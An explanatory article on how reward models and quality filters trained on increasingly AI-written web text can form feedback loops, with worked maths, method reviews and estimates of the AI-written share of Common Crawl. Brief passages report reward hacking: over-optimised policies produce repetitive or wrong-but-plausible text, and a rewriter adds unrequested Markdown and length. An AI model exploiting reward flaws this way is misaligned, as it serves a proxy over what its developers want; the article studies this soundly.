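# Feedback loops when reward models learn from text that AI systems wrote

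## What is the loop, and what are its parts?

A reward model is a program that scores text. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write text that scores well. Reward models also learn from text, and language models now write a growing share of the text available to learn from. This can create a feedback loop, in which a language model learns to write what one reward model scores highly, its writing is added to the available text, and the next reward model learns from it.

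### Language models and reward models

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The largest source of this text is the public web, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

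A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

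Reward models are part of that further training. Developers usually make one by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number, the reward. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the early systems, human judges chose between the answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work in which another language model chooses. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no judges and builds its pairs from raw web text.

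The standard training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first text wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

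loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, and adjusts the scores more when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the gap.

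Because its loss has no term for quality, a reward model learns whatever separates the chosen texts from the rejected ones in its data, which may be accuracy or a turn of phrase.

### Training a policy on the reward

The policy (π) is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning. In each round of training, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

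Pushed too far, this goes wrong, since the reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Lambert lists some of the results: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and arrives at a badly wrong answer. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

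Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref. It is the average, over answers that π writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

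π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If two answers start out equally probable and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 73% of their combined probability when β = 1 and 88% when β = 0.5. When β = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as probable as the other. A larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, therefore makes the policy favour the higher-scoring answer less, but the policy still favours it, even if the extra point came from a flaw in the reward model.

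### The four steps

1. A developer fits a reward model to a corpus, that is, a collection of text.
2. The developer trains a policy to raise that reward.
3. People publish the policy's text, or the developer stores it.
4. A developer fits the next reward model to the corpus, which now includes the new text.

If a stock phrase happens to be slightly more common among the chosen texts in the first corpus, three steps follow almost automatically: the reward model gives the phrase a small bonus, the policy learns to use it more, and the policy's text carries it into the corpus.

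The fourth step is less certain. For the next reward model to raise the bonus, the phrase has to turn up more often in chosen texts than in rejected ones. If the policy's text lands equally on both sides, the phrase no longer separates them and the Bradley–Terry loss has no reason to reward it. Whether the loop amplifies a flaw thus depends a good deal on how somebody builds the pairs, and merely finding model-written text in a corpus does not settle the matter. (Model-written text here means text that a language model generated or substantially revised.)

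There is much better evidence for the individual steps than for the whole loop. Fan and colleagues carried out the first two steps by fitting rewards to web text and training policies on those rewards, with a penalty like the one above. Visokay and colleagues measured the outcome of the third. Neither group traced one reward's influence through the full loop to the next reward.

### A slow loop through the web, a fast one inside the laboratory

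In the slow version of the loop, model-written text reaches new reward models through the public web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained text that a language model had generated or edited. They conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. The mathematical text on which Fan and colleagues trained their reward models also came from Common Crawl. These findings make the slow loop plausible but don't show that it has happened, because the 24% estimate is for the archive in August 2026 and the mathematical text is a small, filtered and older part of it. Detectors of model-written text also can't identify which reward, if any, shaped a page.

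People also choose what reaches the web. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point to Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and only those enlarged pictures went into a public dataset called JourneyDB. Choosing which of a model's outputs become training data is called curation, and a person or a reward model can do it. On the web, curated output from many companies' models mixes with human writing, and each turn of the loop has to wait for publication, crawling and a new round of training.

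The same loop can form inside a laboratory within one development cycle. Zhong and colleagues describe methods in which a reward model ranks a language model's answers and the developer trains the model further on the best ones. Two well-documented systems show the scale of this reuse. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek sampled answers from its reasoning model R1 towards the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, filtered them and built a set of about 800,000 training examples. The recipe for Tülu 3 includes about a million preference pairs that he describes as "on-policy", meaning that the model in training wrote the answers.

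The two cases involve different parts of the loop. DeepSeek's examples went straight back into training the policy. About three quarters of them were reasoning problems, whose answers a program can often check, so a learned reward has fewer chances to pass on its quirks. Preference pairs like Tülu 3's are the kind of data reward models learn from, so they come closer to the fourth step. Neither case shows an error growing from one round to the next. The clearest public example of that is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward and warns that reusing rewarded outputs as training data can reinforce the habit.

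### How the loop differs from model collapse

Readers who have heard of AI systems training on their own output probably know it as model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought to wide notice with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of the term, some of them in conflict. The relevant definition here is loss of variety. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when a model learns from an earlier model's output, rare cases appear in the sample less often than they should, and each generation loses a little more of them.

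Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows the mechanism in its simplest form. Someone fits a bell curve to real data, draws the same number of new points from it, throws the old points away, fits a new curve to the new points, and repeats. The curve narrows towards a spike. Its centre also drifts, because each fit to a finite sample is slightly off and the errors accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that this drift is random, so two runs will produce spikes in different places.

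A reward changes this because it affects which outputs the next model trains on. In the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues, a model produces several candidates, a chooser picks one according to the Bradley–Terry rule (extended to more than two options), and the next model trains only on the picks. When there are many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of a text with reward r by e^r, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. After t rounds the factor is e^(t×r). This is the solution of the penalised training problem with β = 1/t, so repeated selection amounts to policy training with a penalty that weakens each round.

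Errors now push the model in a consistent direction. Suppose two phrasings are equally good and equally common, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher. After ten rounds the favoured phrasing has 73% of the probability, and after fifty it has more than 99%. A second run would favour the same phrasing. Variety disappears here too, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that differences in reward among the outputs shrink to zero, so the result can look like model collapse from outside. The consistent push is useful when the reward tracks quality, which is why developers select outputs in the first place.

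Selection also weakens the usual remedy for model collapse, which is to keep human text in the training mix to restore the missing variety. Selection pushes the model toward higher-reward text in every round, and mixing in human text limits that shift but doesn't remove it. Ferbach and colleagues show that a model that starts from human data, and has the same data mixed in at every round, still ends with a higher average of e^r than the human data has.

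Two assumptions may limit how far this applies to the four-step loop. Their proof assumes a reward that never changes, whereas the fourth step fits a new one. The sharpest results, like many of those on model collapse, also assume that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers keep their older data. This objection is fair, and it is why the proportion of old and new text matters so much in what follows.

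### Settling, drifting and lock-in

The theory that fits a changing reward is performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later trained and judged on. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty can draw drivers to it and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, measure the strength of this effect by its sensitivity, ε. If two versions of a model differ by one unit in their parameters, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on its data and there is no loop.

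The other recurring quantity is η, the synthetic share of each round's data. The rest is reference data, such as text known to be written by people. The loop does not change the distribution of the reference data.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | the parameters of the reward model |
| π | the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability |
| p | the policy's output distribution, where only that matters |
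| ε | sensitivity: the furthest the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit |
| η | synthetic share: the fraction of each round's training data that comes from curated model output |

A loop settles when each round of retraining changes the model less than the one before and the process approaches the same end point wherever it began. Suppose each round halves the share of texts with a certain phrase, then adds ten percentage points. The share goes to 10%, 15% and 17.5% if it starts at 0%, and to 55%, 37.5% and 28.75% if it starts at 90%. Both sequences approach 20%. A model at such an end point is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data its own use produces returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers. The comparison is a useful warning, because retraining stops changing the share at 20% whether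 or not 20% is the right share.

Drifting means the changes do not die away. The drift may go in one direction, as when every round adds twenty words to the average answer, or it may be a random walk, like that of the bell curve's centre.

Lock-in also reaches a stable state, but chance differences early on determine which one. Suppose two phrasings are equally good, and the reward favours the more common one so strongly that each round squares the odds between them. A phrasing that starts with 51% of the texts has about 93% after six rounds, while one that starts with 49% has about 7%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that both lock-in and settling can occur in a system where users select a model's outputs and their preferences shift towards what the model shows them. (The paper's w stands for those preferences,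 not for a reward model's parameters.) When the model trains only on selected output, an option with a large enough head start takes over completely. When the share of reference data is high enough, the system reaches the same end state from every starting point.

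## How can a reward be learned from web text without human judges?

The Bradley–Terry loss needs pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. Hiring people to mark them is slow and expensive. A language model can do it for less money. Fan and colleagues estimate that writing and judging the 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, would cost about $2,170 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers have found several ways to avoid these costs by using something already in web text, or attached to it, to decide which text is better. Their choice of the worse text matters as much to the feedback loop as their choice of the better one.

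### True continuations against false ones

Fan and colleagues assume that a document's actual continuation is better than a passage taken from elsewhere. They join the documents of a corpus into one stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the answer.

The reward model then processes the chunks in batches, scoring every beginning in a batch with every continuation in it. For each beginning, its own continuation counts as chosen and all the others count as rejected. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without human labels.

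A batch of three short documents shows the arithmetic. Their beginnings are:

- Room: "A room is 24 by 48 feet and its space diagonal is 56 feet. The square of its height is"
- Fractions: "To add 1/3 and 1/4, write both as twelfths:"
- Triangle: "Two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°, so"

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives these scores, with the true continuations in bold:

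| Beginning | "256, so it is 16 feet high" | "4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12" | "the third is 70°" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | **1.5** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fractions | 0.0 | **1.0** | −1.0 |
| Triangle | 1.0 | −0.5 | **0.5** |

Write s(i, j) for the score of continuation j after beginning i. The loss is the average, over all pairs with i ≠ j, of

−log σ(s(i, i) − s(i, j))

In the first row, the gaps are 2 and 1, which give losses of 0.13 and 0.31. The second row has the same losses. In the third row, the reward model mistakenly scores the sentence about the room above the right answer. That comparison has a loss of 0.97, nearly half of the total for the batch. The average loss over the six comparisons is 0.36, and training reduces it mostly by correcting this mistake.

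Fan and colleagues add a second term, which keeps scores near zero. They add the average squared score of the chosen texts to that of the rejected texts, then multiply the sum by a small number, 0.01 in their main runs. The term adds only 0.016 in this example, but it grows quickly as scores move away from zero. It adds about 206 for a pair scored 102 and 101 and only 0.05 for a pair scored 2 and 1, although the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both pairs. Fan and colleagues included the term because raw web text is a noisy training signal, and without it the reward model can become very confident about accidental patterns in the corpus.

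The pairing is also balanced, which matters for the feedback loop. Each continuation in the table is chosen over the other two in its own row and rejected once in each of the other rows, so it is chosen as often as it is rejected. Suppose all scores are equal, and the reward model then adds one point to any continuation with a certain stock phrase, whatever came before it. If only the sentence about the room has the phrase, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 in the two comparisons where that sentence is chosen and rises to 1.31 in the two where it is rejected. The average loss over those four comparisons rises from 0.69 to 0.81, so training works against a bonus that ignores the beginning.

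The reward model can still learn to favor a second half that matches the first. When a language model has written a whole page, both halves share its habits, and scoring that match higher lowers the loss. The same holds for a page written by a person. Model-written text therefore enters this kind of training on both sides, and any advantage it gains should depend on the prompt.

### How good the web-trained reward is

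Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks, which is very little for a language model. The text came from FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, two collections of mathematical pages filtered from Common Crawl. The researchers chose mathematics so they could separate what a reward learns within its subject from what carries over to others.

They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones in mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and other areas. A reward model built on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gained up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on mathematics. It also gained 5.4 points on safety, although the training pages presumably contained little about safety.

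These gains are measured from an untrained model, and each is taken at the highest point on its learning curve. Five untrained versions of the model, which differed only in their random initial numbers, averaged about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 30%. The trained model's 36.2% is clearly above that range, so it did learn something, but Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model of the same size, scored 74.7%, more than twice as high. The method did better when it started from a stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It reached 57.0%, fifth among the listed reward models of that size.

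Fan and colleagues also varied the recipe on the Llama model, one part at a time:

| Recipe | Gain in mathematics | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipe: batches of 32, FineMath, cuts allowed mid-sentence | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +1.0 |
| InfiMM-WebMath as the corpus | +14.2 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +0.8 |
| No term keeping scores near zero | +16.9 | +6.4 |

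Larger batches help because the number of comparisons grows almost with the square of the batch size. FineMath gives better results than InfiMM-WebMath, which fits an earlier finding that FineMath is also better for training language models.

It is more surprising that cutting text mid-sentence works better than respecting sentence boundaries. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because it makes the rejected texts harder to identify. Their procedure for respecting sentences discards many stretches of text, so the chunks left in a batch come from unrelated pages and the false continuations are easy to spot. When cuts can fall anywhere, many chunks in a batch are neighbours from the same page. A false continuation then has the right topic and vocabulary, and the reward model has to detect that it doesn't follow from the preceding text. If this explanation is right, most of what the reward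 model learns comes from the difficulty of its rejected texts.

Benchmark scores only approximate usefulness, so Fan and colleagues tested their reward models in two applications. The first was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, up to 32 in these tests, and the reward model picks one. Accuracy generally rose with N, and rose more when a larger model wrote the answers. Two Skywork reward models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, did better in most settings, but the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes beat one of them. Without the term that keeps scores near zero, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a small N and then fell below that of a random pick. Choosing the highest of 32 scores favors answers that the reward model greatly overrates as well as answers that are good.

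The other use was training a policy, the second step of the loop. For each problem the policy wrote eight answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. With the web-trained reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of harder problems. Most of that gain did not depend on the web pairs. As a control, Fan and colleagues trained the same policy with rewards from the same Qwen model before it had seen any of the pairs, when its score layer still held random numbers, and the policy reached 39.9%.

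So about 13 of the 15 points did not depend on anything learned from the pairs. The trained reward beat the control by 0.7 to 2.1 points in every comparison across two policies and two sets of problems, so the web text had a real but small effect. Much of the rest of the gain may come from the underlying Qwen model, which is another way older text can influence a new reward.

Fan and colleagues did not check how much of their corpus came from language models, so the share is unknown. One sample page in the paper, a forum discussion of Fermat's principle, is almost certainly human work because its comments are dated September 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The method could run on a corpus written entirely by models, since the pairing does not take into account who wrote the text.

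### Telling one model's writing from another's

In POLAR, web text supplies only the opening words. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, take a beginning of up to 1,024 tokens from a pretraining corpus and give it to two language models. Model A continues it twice and model B continues it once. One of A's texts becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score A's other text above B's:

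loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁))

Here r(A₁, A₂) is the score of text A₂ when A₁ is the reference. The good text is the one by the same author as the reference, and the bad text is the one by a different author, regardless of quality. If the reference is by a weak model A, another text by A is still preferred to one by a strong model B. Some models tended to repeat themselves endlessly. Dou and colleagues shortened the repetitions but deliberately left traces of them, because they help identify the author.

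It is not obvious why this should produce a reward at all. The argument starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The fraction is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely a text is under one source than under another. On this view, every reward describes how a target policy differs from the starting policy. Dou and colleagues infer that a model trained extensively to tell policies apart already has most of the abilities a reward model needs, and that a sample of the target policy's writing can supply the rest.

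POLAR does without human judges only in its first stage of training, which used 3.60 trillion tokens from 184 models, counting 78 snapshots of a single model at different points in its own training. Human judges then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to score the second-best answer above the worst, with the best as the reference.

The researchers measured that stage's contribution with an ablation, removing parts of the method one by one. InternLM3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, averaged 56.5% on 20 benchmarks before training on any reward. With a conventional reward model, fitted to the human rankings alone, it reached 59.7%. Showing the reward model a reference answer raised this to 60.8%, and adding the pretraining on model authorship raised it to 63.2%. The pretraining accounts for about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. That is more than the web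 pairs added to policy training in Fan and colleagues' work, but the pretraining took 912 GPUs running for 175 hours.

Every pair in POLAR's pretraining has model-written text on both sides. No pair compares a person's continuation with a model's, so this stage gives no direct reason to score either kind higher. A feedback loop can come from the reference, which is the text POLAR rewards a policy for resembling. Dou and colleagues say that either people or a strong language model can write it. When a language model writes it, the policy learns to write more like that model, and so does any later model that learns from the policy's text.

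Other methods also start with unlabelled text and finish with human preferences. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a reward model to generate pairs of answers to a prompt, with neither marked as better. A language model can write both answers, so here too the reward model can learn from unlabelled AI-written text.

### Quality filters

Most web pages make poor training data, so developers of pretraining corpora score every page and keep the best. The scorer, called a quality filter, is usually a small classifier trained on good and bad examples. Its score measures how much more a new page resembles the good examples than the bad ones. Like a reward model, the filter assigns a number to a text, though it is often trained with an ordinary classification loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss.

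*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) describes one of the best-known classifiers of this kind. Its good pile combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad pile is a random sample of web pages. Each pile holds about 200,000 documents. The developers kept the top 10% of pages by the classifier's score. A language model trained on those pages averaged 41.0 on the project's core set of tests, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia was the good pile.

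OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, so the classifier's examples of good text include model-written text, while its examples of bad text come from the ordinary web. Any trait that distinguishes the two sets will affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier, examined its most extreme scores, and concluded that it may have learned to rate news articles as low quality because they are not in question-and-answer format.

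IBM's *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the DCLM classifier together with one of its own, trained on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 bad ones. Of the good documents, 190,000 are textbooks, stories and articles that the language model Mixtral wrote. The other 10,000 are web pages that a larger Mixtral model rated at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. The bad documents are web pages that the larger model rated 2 or lower.

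Here, 95% of the winners come from one family of language models and all the losers come from the web, so a phrase that Mixtral overuses is strong evidence that a page is a winner. In the continuation method, a stock phrase appears equally often among winners and losers. Gohari and colleagues had sensible reasons for their design, since Mixtral's textbooks are clean and cheap, but the classifier cannot separate that cleanliness from Mixtral's stock phrases.

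A model's preferences can also enter through the labels. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational corpus, was trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). The rated pages were ordinary web pages, yet when *It's All Training* (2026) ran the filter on samples from six corpora, a fully synthetic corpus scored highest.

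Model-written text doesn't have to be confined to either the good or the bad training examples. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, built a filter for pages that mix images and text. They had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write the text at four levels of quality, from nonsense to excellent, and added about 4,000 captions from existing datasets to the top level. Almost all their training data is model-written, including the bad examples, so whether a model wrote the text is a poor predictor of its label. *Blu-WERP* (2025) tested a less reassuring variant, which used the highest-scoring pages of its own dataset as the good examples for the next classifier. This creates a small feedback loop even though no policy is involved.

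### From filter to reward

A filter only selects existing text, but its score becomes a reward when a developer trains a policy to raise it. Several groups have done this.

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of excerpts from educational web pages and pick the better one on a given criterion, such as factual accuracy or clear structure. A smaller model learned to predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, and its best version agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 91.7% of new pairs. Garrod and colleagues used this scorer to pick pretraining data from 322 million documents, then used the same scores to train a Qwen model to write educational answers. Both excerpts in a pair come from the web, so either can be model-written, but GPT-4.1-mini's choices determine which one is labeled better.

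In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small language model to rewrite web pages so that more of the web could be used. Most of the reward came from DataMan, a language model that rates text on 13 criteria. Three other terms rewarded the rewriter for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. The share of pages with DataMan's top score rose from 20% to 60%.

The rewritten pages also scored well on DCLM's filter, which was not part of the reward. The cutoff for the top tenth was about 0.018 among the original pages and more than 0.2 among the rewritten ones. Yu and Xiong put that top tenth into a pretraining mixture, half original and half rewritten. Language models trained on it beat models trained on original pages alone by 3.7% to 14.5%, so the higher scores reflected some real improvement, at least by that measure.

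They also tried removing the three terms for faithfulness. The quality score rose sharply, but the rewriter stopped preserving the original's meaning and structure. Removing only the structure term made the rewriter use too much Markdown, a simple code for headings and lists, and removing only the length term made its pages much longer. The rewriter had picked up habits that nobody asked for and that its reward did not penalise, which is the second step of the loop on a small scale.

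The third step follows at once in such projects, because the rewritten text is made to go into a corpus. Like *RePro*, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained a generator on a quality reward, and the average quality score rose from 3.28 for the original pages to 4.26 for the rephrased ones. Yu and Xiong did not fit a new filter to their enlarged corpus, so their experiment did not include the fourth step. A developer who trains the next filter on "good" pages sampled from such a corpus would take that step, perhaps without knowing it.

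### Votes from readers

Readers of Stack Exchange and Reddit vote on replies, so developers can get preference data without hiring judges. For a given question, a reply with many votes becomes the chosen text, and one with fewer votes becomes the rejected text. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this as a training stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained their preference models (another name for reward models) first on many such pairs and then on a smaller set of comparisons made for the purpose.

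Votes depend on more than a reply's quality. For instance, an early reply has longer to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) deals with this by using a pair of Reddit replies only when the one with more votes was posted later. SHP is still in use. Fan and colleagues list ten datasets that are combined in an open recipe for preference training, including 93,301 pairs from SHP.

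The largest recent effort is *WorldPM* (2025), which trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from public forums. When Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five existing reward models, a version of WorldPM gave the best average result of the five for each of the four policies they trained. That version was also trained on UltraFeedback and was by far the largest of the five, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the forum votes contributed.

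Model-written text enters vote-based training data when users post it. If readers upvote a chatbot's answer, it joins the chosen texts and the reward for its habits rises, but if they recognise it and vote it down, that reward falls. DCLM's filter uses Reddit votes more crudely. Its positive examples include popular explanations, but its negative examples are random web pages rather than unpopular replies to the same questions. Much of what the classifier learns may therefore be the difference between Reddit and the rest of the web.

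## How much of the web do language models now write?

As model-written text spreads across the web, all these methods take in more of it. In the most thorough measurement so far, Visokay and colleagues put the share of model-written pages at about 24% in August 2026. Their method matters because no tool can reliably detect whether a model wrote a page.

### Counting with detectors that make mistakes

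Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated from January 2019 to August 2026. In each snapshot, they ranked domains (whole sites, such as wordpress.org) by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They split the ranking into six tiers and sampled from each, so that the sample would include the few hundred most central sites as well as the millions of small ones. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

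Two detectors then judged the pages. Open Pangram, a language model trained to recognise AI writing, scored all of them. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only the pages containing English. Both detectors miss some model-written pages and flag some human ones, so the share they flag is not the true share. If θ is the true share, then

share flagged = θ × detection rate + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

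and therefore

θ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The researchers estimated the false-positive rate from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when language models wrote very little of the web and nearly every flag was therefore a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. As a check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

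The detection rate was measured on collections of text whose origin is known. In one collection, Open Pangram flagged 72% of the English texts that models had written. If a detector with that detection rate and a 4.5% false positive rate flags 20% of pages, the implied true share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 23%.

The full calculation is a Bayesian version of this. It treats the error rates as uncertain, lets the false-positive rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and tier, and weights the results to match the mix of pages in each snapshot. Its 95% interval for August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%.

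The real uncertainty is wider than that, because nobody knows who wrote the recent pages and so nobody can measure the detectors' mistakes on them. The calculation lets the error rates change once, after 2021, and then holds them fixed. If the false-positive rate in the example had risen to 10%, the same 20% of flags would imply a true share of 16%. In a trial on part of the data, Visokay and colleagues let the rate vary from snapshot to snapshot, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much it could vary. The second detector, Binoculars, was nearly uninformative on real web pages, so the estimate rests mostly on Open Pangram.

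### Small sites and English pages

The share of the web written by language models has clearly risen. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The AI-written share is lowest, at 11.6%, in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It is 27.5% in the least central tier, which includes the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon. The two least central tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase. Differences in language, length and type of domain explain almost none of the gap between the tiers.

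The model-written share is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. A developer who samples pages at random will therefore collect much more model-written text than one who favours universities and public bodies.

### Why other counts give 10% or 50%

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite estimates that AI writes about 50% of new English articles, based on the average of three detectors.

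| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The pages among these with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 | 50% |

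Much of the spread comes from what each group counted. Search Engine Journal points out that Pew Research Center scored every English page it collected, including forums and home pages, while Graphite kept only articles and listicles of at least 100 words. Filtering by date also changes Pew's result a lot, though Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

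The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, since both groups used the same detector. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages without their length limit and without first extracting the main text. That closes most of the gap, but Pew's 10% is still below the range. Pew also chose its own cutoff for the detector's score and did not correct for errors.

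The trends differ too. Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was still 49.9% a year later, while the share of all pages kept climbing. The overall share can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off because old pages stay online. Suppose an archive starts with 100 human-written pages and gains 20 a year, half of them model-written. The model-written share of new pages is 50% every year, while the share of the whole archive rises to 8%, 14% and 19% over the first three years.

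The yearly gain shrinks in that example, but the gain Visokay and colleagues measured nearly doubled. Pages in other languages can't explain this, because growth on English-only pages also sped up, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. Perhaps shop pages and home pages are catching up with articles, or sites are replacing old pages faster. A growing number of false positives on recent human writing would produce the same pattern.

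For training, the share of words matters more than the share of pages, because developers measure their corpora in tokens. Pages of 300 words or more are about twice as likely to contain model-written text as pages under 150 words (30.2% against 15.2%). If long, medium and short pages averaged 1,000, 220 and 100 words, the pages with model-written text would hold about 28% of all words. But models won't have written every word on those pages, so their share of all words could be well below 28%.

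### Sites where readers vote

These counts are a poor guide to how much AI text appears on the forums whose votes become preference data. Common Crawl can't reach many social platforms, and when it does capture a comment thread, a detector scores the whole thread as one document. Other researchers have studied the posts directly.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector and ran it on posts from three sites. On the question-and-answer site Quora, the share of answers flagged as AI-written rose from 2.06% in January 2022 to 38.95% in October 2024. On Reddit, the flagged share rose from 1.31% to 2.45% by July 2024. The detector wrongly flags about 1.7% of human-written Reddit comments, so the true share there may have been under 1%.

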